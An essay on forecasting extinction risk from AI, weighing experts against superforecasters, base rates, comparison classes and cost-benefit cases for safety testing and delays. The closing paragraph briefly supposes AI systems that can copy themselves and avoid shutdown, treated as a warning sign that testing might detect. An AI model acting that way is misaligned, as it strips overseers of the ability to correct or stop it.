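Todd finds that AI experts underestimated recent progress less than superforecasters did. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that we should be slower to believe people who call AI all hype if its pace keeps surprising them. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person's record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of how well they will forecast later ones. By that standard, the experts' forecasts of AI progress now deserve more weight than the superforecasters'.

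Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told 80,000 Hours that one might trust superforecasters in normal times and experts when a field is changing quickly. He also said that experts put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where historical data exist, at about 0.004%, and that superforecasters gave almost the same figure. This result counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger.

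But the experts may have done better on AI simply because they expected more change. The XPT's climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. Both results would follow if experts tend to expect rapid change in their own fields. That tendency helps their forecasts while progress is fast, but it would lead them to miss a slowdown.

The label "expert" also covers a wide range of people. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met in the tournament, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

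We also shouldn't assume that the right answer lies between the two groups. Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to take part. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were just wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

### How much should four AI results change our minds?

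The XPT's four AI results favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but only by about 3 to 1 if, as seems more likely, a single advance in language models produced them all. The larger figure is the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

To apply either figure, multiply it by the odds someone gave beforehand that the experts had the better view.

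The smaller figure is rough because it depends on how we combine the four ratios. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave the outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, a ratio of 2.5. If enough progress to produce the least likely result always produced the other three too, the chance of getting all four would equal the chance of that one result. The least likely result was the Olympiad medal, with a ratio of 3.7.

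| Initial belief that the experts had the better view | If the results are independent | If they are one surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 75% |
| 20% | 94% | 43% |
| 5% | 77% | 14% |

The last column is probably closer to the truth. Someone who thinks the four results contain two separate surprises should multiply the odds by about 8, which would raise a starting probability of 20% to 67%. The calculation also treats each group as having one view, although forecasters within each group disagreed.

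Even the factor of 65 concerns how fast AI improves. The risk of extinction depends on more than that:

P(extinction from AI) = P(sufficiently advanced AI) × P(extinction if such AI exists)

The four results bear mainly on the first term. After the tournament, its organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the AI experts' 3%. A typical superforecaster who accepted this timing would therefore still be much less worried than the typical AI expert.

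The 22 participants in the later study of sceptics and worriers differed even more over the second term. Both sides thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, but the worriers initially put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. A test score can't settle the sources of disagreement that Karger describes in 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview. He says the evidence pointed to different expectations about the longer term and to general differences in worldview, such as how well regulators respond to new dangers.

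It may still be reasonable to move a little towards the experts' estimates of extinction risk. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI systems safe, and someone who misunderstood how AI would develop may also have misunderstood its dangers. But the size of that adjustment is a matter of judgement, and the results give no basis for multiplying the odds of extinction by 65, or even by 3.

### Relying on trends and base rates

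Another option is to trust mechanical rules over people. In the XPT, even the median of all participants failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Extrapolating trends has also predicted some striking changes. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that people who extrapolate this way had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

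People who rely on base rates often expect less change. A forecaster quoted on the blog New Savanna (2025) recommends giving them a lot of weight on questions about AI, because assuming that the future will resemble the past has worked well for forecasters.

Sempere replies that a forecast of no change can do well until it suddenly fails. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and the first one starts in the fiftieth year, someone who always says 0% will have a better record for 49 years than someone who always says 2%. Once the pandemic starts, their average Brier scores are 0.0200 and 0.0196, so the 2% forecaster is only slightly ahead. Sempere also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of relatively slow technological change, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates.

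Forecasts based on trends vary with which trend the forecaster extends and for how long. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the XPT forecasts with inputs that Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress, including the yearly growth in spending on the most expensive training run.

| Source | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 6.4–11% | 1.9 to 2.8 times |
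| XPT experts | 5.7–19.5% | 1.7 to 5.9 times |
| Epoch AI | 34–91.4% | 19 to 660 times |

The experts' range is much closer to the superforecasters' than to Epoch AI's. Anyone who thinks the trend will continue should therefore expect spending to grow faster than either group did. But no company can multiply its spending indefinitely, and a trend alone does not show when the growth will stop. Forecasters can check a one-year extrapolation before the error grows large, but after ten years the high end of Epoch AI's range is about 35 times the low end.

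Forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI by extending a trend from today's accidents. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low risk. But that count would describe current systems, and people are worried about much more capable ones. Trends are useful for judging when such systems might arrive, but they can't replace an argument about what would happen next.

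### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should ask how a forecaster reached a number before acting on it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a comparable set of past cases nor a reliable theory for extinction from AI, so they regard estimates of its probability as guesses. They accept forecasts for private decisions and academic work, but say a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of guesses that reasonable people can reject.

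They also argue that a good record can't make such a guess credible. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A researcher would need about a hundred million questions with the log score, and a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

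Those figures depend heavily on the test's design. If both forecasters answered the same questions, a test using the Brier score would need about 80,000 questions. If every event also had a chance below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Such a test is difficult but possible in principle. However, nobody has collected 800 unrelated cases that resemble extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no existing record can validate an estimate of that risk.

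Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. When Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", readers may understand "negligible" very differently. She gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, on which commentators contradicted each other for weeks. The Metaculus crowd put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and raised it to 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. This shows how forecasters can revise a probability as evidence changes, but the horizon was about a year at most, and they had many past wars to compare the invasion with.

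Numerical estimates can also expose inconsistent beliefs that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Another of Hickman's examples shows this by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a major cyberattack, which the sceptic thinks has a 1% chance of occurring. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate.

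Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. They answer part of this objection in a footnote, where they say that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. Accepting that political principle does not make the risk any smaller.

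### From "unreliable" to "improbable"

Some writers go further and treat the weakness of long-range forecasts as a reason to worry less, though anyone who dismisses a forecast still has to decide what to believe instead. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, for example, draws on Tetlock's research to conclude that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores".

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) observes that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* objects that this treats ignorance as a reason for reassurance. If a hundred-mile-long alien ship approached Earth, one could list 100 things its crew might want, only one of which was to kill everyone. That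 wouldn't make the chance of their wanting to kill everyone 1%, and adding another 100 harmless possibilities wouldn't halve it. The article's own claim that total uncertainty means 50% has a similar flaw. Someone who knew nothing about the ship would have to give 50% each to conquest, trade and scientific research as its main purpose, which adds up to 150%.

Cowen's better argument is that destruction is easier to imagine than the many adjustments that let a society survive. If so, people who think about AI for a long time may talk themselves into pessimism. That would be a reason to lower their estimates of the risk, but not a guide to how much. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Richard Ngo reads Cowen as arguing instead that modern civilisation depends on optimism in the face of *Knightian* uncertainty, which people can't express as a probability. On this reading, Cowen's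 conclusion that society should go ahead rests on an attitude to the unknown rather than an estimate of the risk.

To see what unreliability does to a probability, suppose someone trusts a forecast with weight w and otherwise falls back on what they would have believed without it:

revised probability = w × forecast + (1 − w) × starting point

The table applies a weight of one half to three forecasts of extinction from AI.

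| Forecast | Starting point of 0.1% | Starting point of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 33% (Alexander, before the XPT) | 17% | 22% |

A reader who distrusts a forecast moves back towards the estimate they held before seeing it, which may be higher or lower than the forecast. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* concludes that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Someone who argues that the true risk is below the superforecasters' 0.38% because that figure is unreliable must already have another reason to expect a lower risk.

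Doubt about a forecast date should also make both a very early date and a late one seem more likely. Suppose someone's forecast for the arrival of AGI is a normal distribution centered on 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years. This gives a 2% chance of arrival before 2030 and an 84% chance before 2060. If the poor record of long-range forecasting leads them to double the standard deviation, the chance of arrival before 2030 rises to 16% and the chance before 2060 falls to 69%.

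### Choosing a comparison class

Sceptics often support a low starting point by citing past predictions that failed. McCluskey says many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the latest of many episodes of hype. Others recalled that the internet had affected economic growth less than its enthusiasts predicted. But a base rate depends on which past cases we count, and an event can belong to several classes. Tetlock's example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is a Greek exit from the euro. One could compare it with other failed negotiations, other withdrawals from international agreements, or other forced changes of currency.

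Astral Codex Ten gives two opposite classes for extinction from AI. Of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, none has killed everyone. On about a dozen occasions, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor, and the predecessor has died out every time. An old rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids estimates of exactly 0% or 100% by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

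estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

It gives about 1% for the inventions and 93% for the species. Neither class is convincing. People could only observe a record in which no invention had caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record one that did. Some of the earlier human species may have evolved into their successors instead of dying out because of them.

Classes for the arrival of a technology can differ almost as widely. AI research has gone on under that name since 1956, or for 70 years. If each year without AGI counts as one failure, Laplace's rule implies that the chance of success within the next T years is

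T / (70 + T + 1)

which is 25% for the 24 years to 2050. But if companies put ten times as much work into AI over those years as researchers have in the past 70, we could count units of work instead and set T at 700. The chance then comes to 91%. Both calculations use the same record of failure.

A list of failed predictions does not show how often predictions fail unless the successes are counted too. In several of the studies, roughly 35% to 45% of technology forecasts made decades ago were right, so that record does not imply a low base rate. Muehlhauser complains that people tend to argue from a few chosen anecdotes, citing prescient forecasts to show that long-range forecasting works or embarrassing ones to show that it doesn't. A technology's absence so far also does not show that it will never arrive, because every existing technology was once absent too.

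Sempere took a middle course and looked at how often technologies had gone through sudden jumps. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* reports that he used this to estimate a 30% chance of a "large and robust" discontinuity in AI. His estimate concerns progress rather than extinction, but it is at least based on cases of the kind of change in dispute.

Forecasters can test a comparison class by checking what it implies about the next few years against what happens. Classing AI with earlier hype implied slow improvement on benchmarks, which was wrong. The economy has so far responded slowly to AI, as forecasters would have expected if they compared it to the internet. These results support using different classes to forecast benchmark progress and economic effects. No such test yet exists for the two classes used to forecast extinction.

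### Acting on a range of estimates

A decision-maker doesn't always have to settle these arguments. Karger recommends checking whether a decision changes if the experts' estimate replaces the superforecasters'. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had mentioned a report by the economist Matt Clancy on whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers. Its results depended on which group's figures Clancy used. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, especially those that help even if the risk is tiny. Englander adds that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

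Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, and a safety measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth its cost if

probability × 0.1 × $100 trillion > cost

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. If preventing such a catastrophe is worth $10 trillion, the expected benefit of preventing it is $213 billion using the superforecasters' estimate and $1.2 trillion using the experts'.

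| Measure | Cost | Worth it if the risk exceeds | At 2.13% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | $20 billion | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Delaying new systems | $500 billion | 5% | No | Yes |

The government can go ahead with the testing without deciding which group to trust, because the testing would be worthwhile even if both groups were far too pessimistic and the true risk were 0.3%. But the delay is worthwhile only if the experts' figure is given at least 29% of the weight.

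The assumed reduction in risk matters as much as the estimated risk. If each measure cut the risk by only a hundredth, the testing would barely be worthwhile on the superforecasters' estimate, and the delay would be justified only if the risk were above 50%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also points out that a forecast may already assume that people will take precautions. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity might be low partly because people would try to deflect it, so it would be a mistake to cancel that effort just because the chance is low.

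When estimates differ on whether an expensive measure is justified, a government can prepare the measure and wait to adopt it until there is evidence that both sides accept. In the study of sceptics and worriers, both groups said they would become more worried if independent testers found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The government could draft the rules for a delay now and bring them into force if the testing programme finds such a system.
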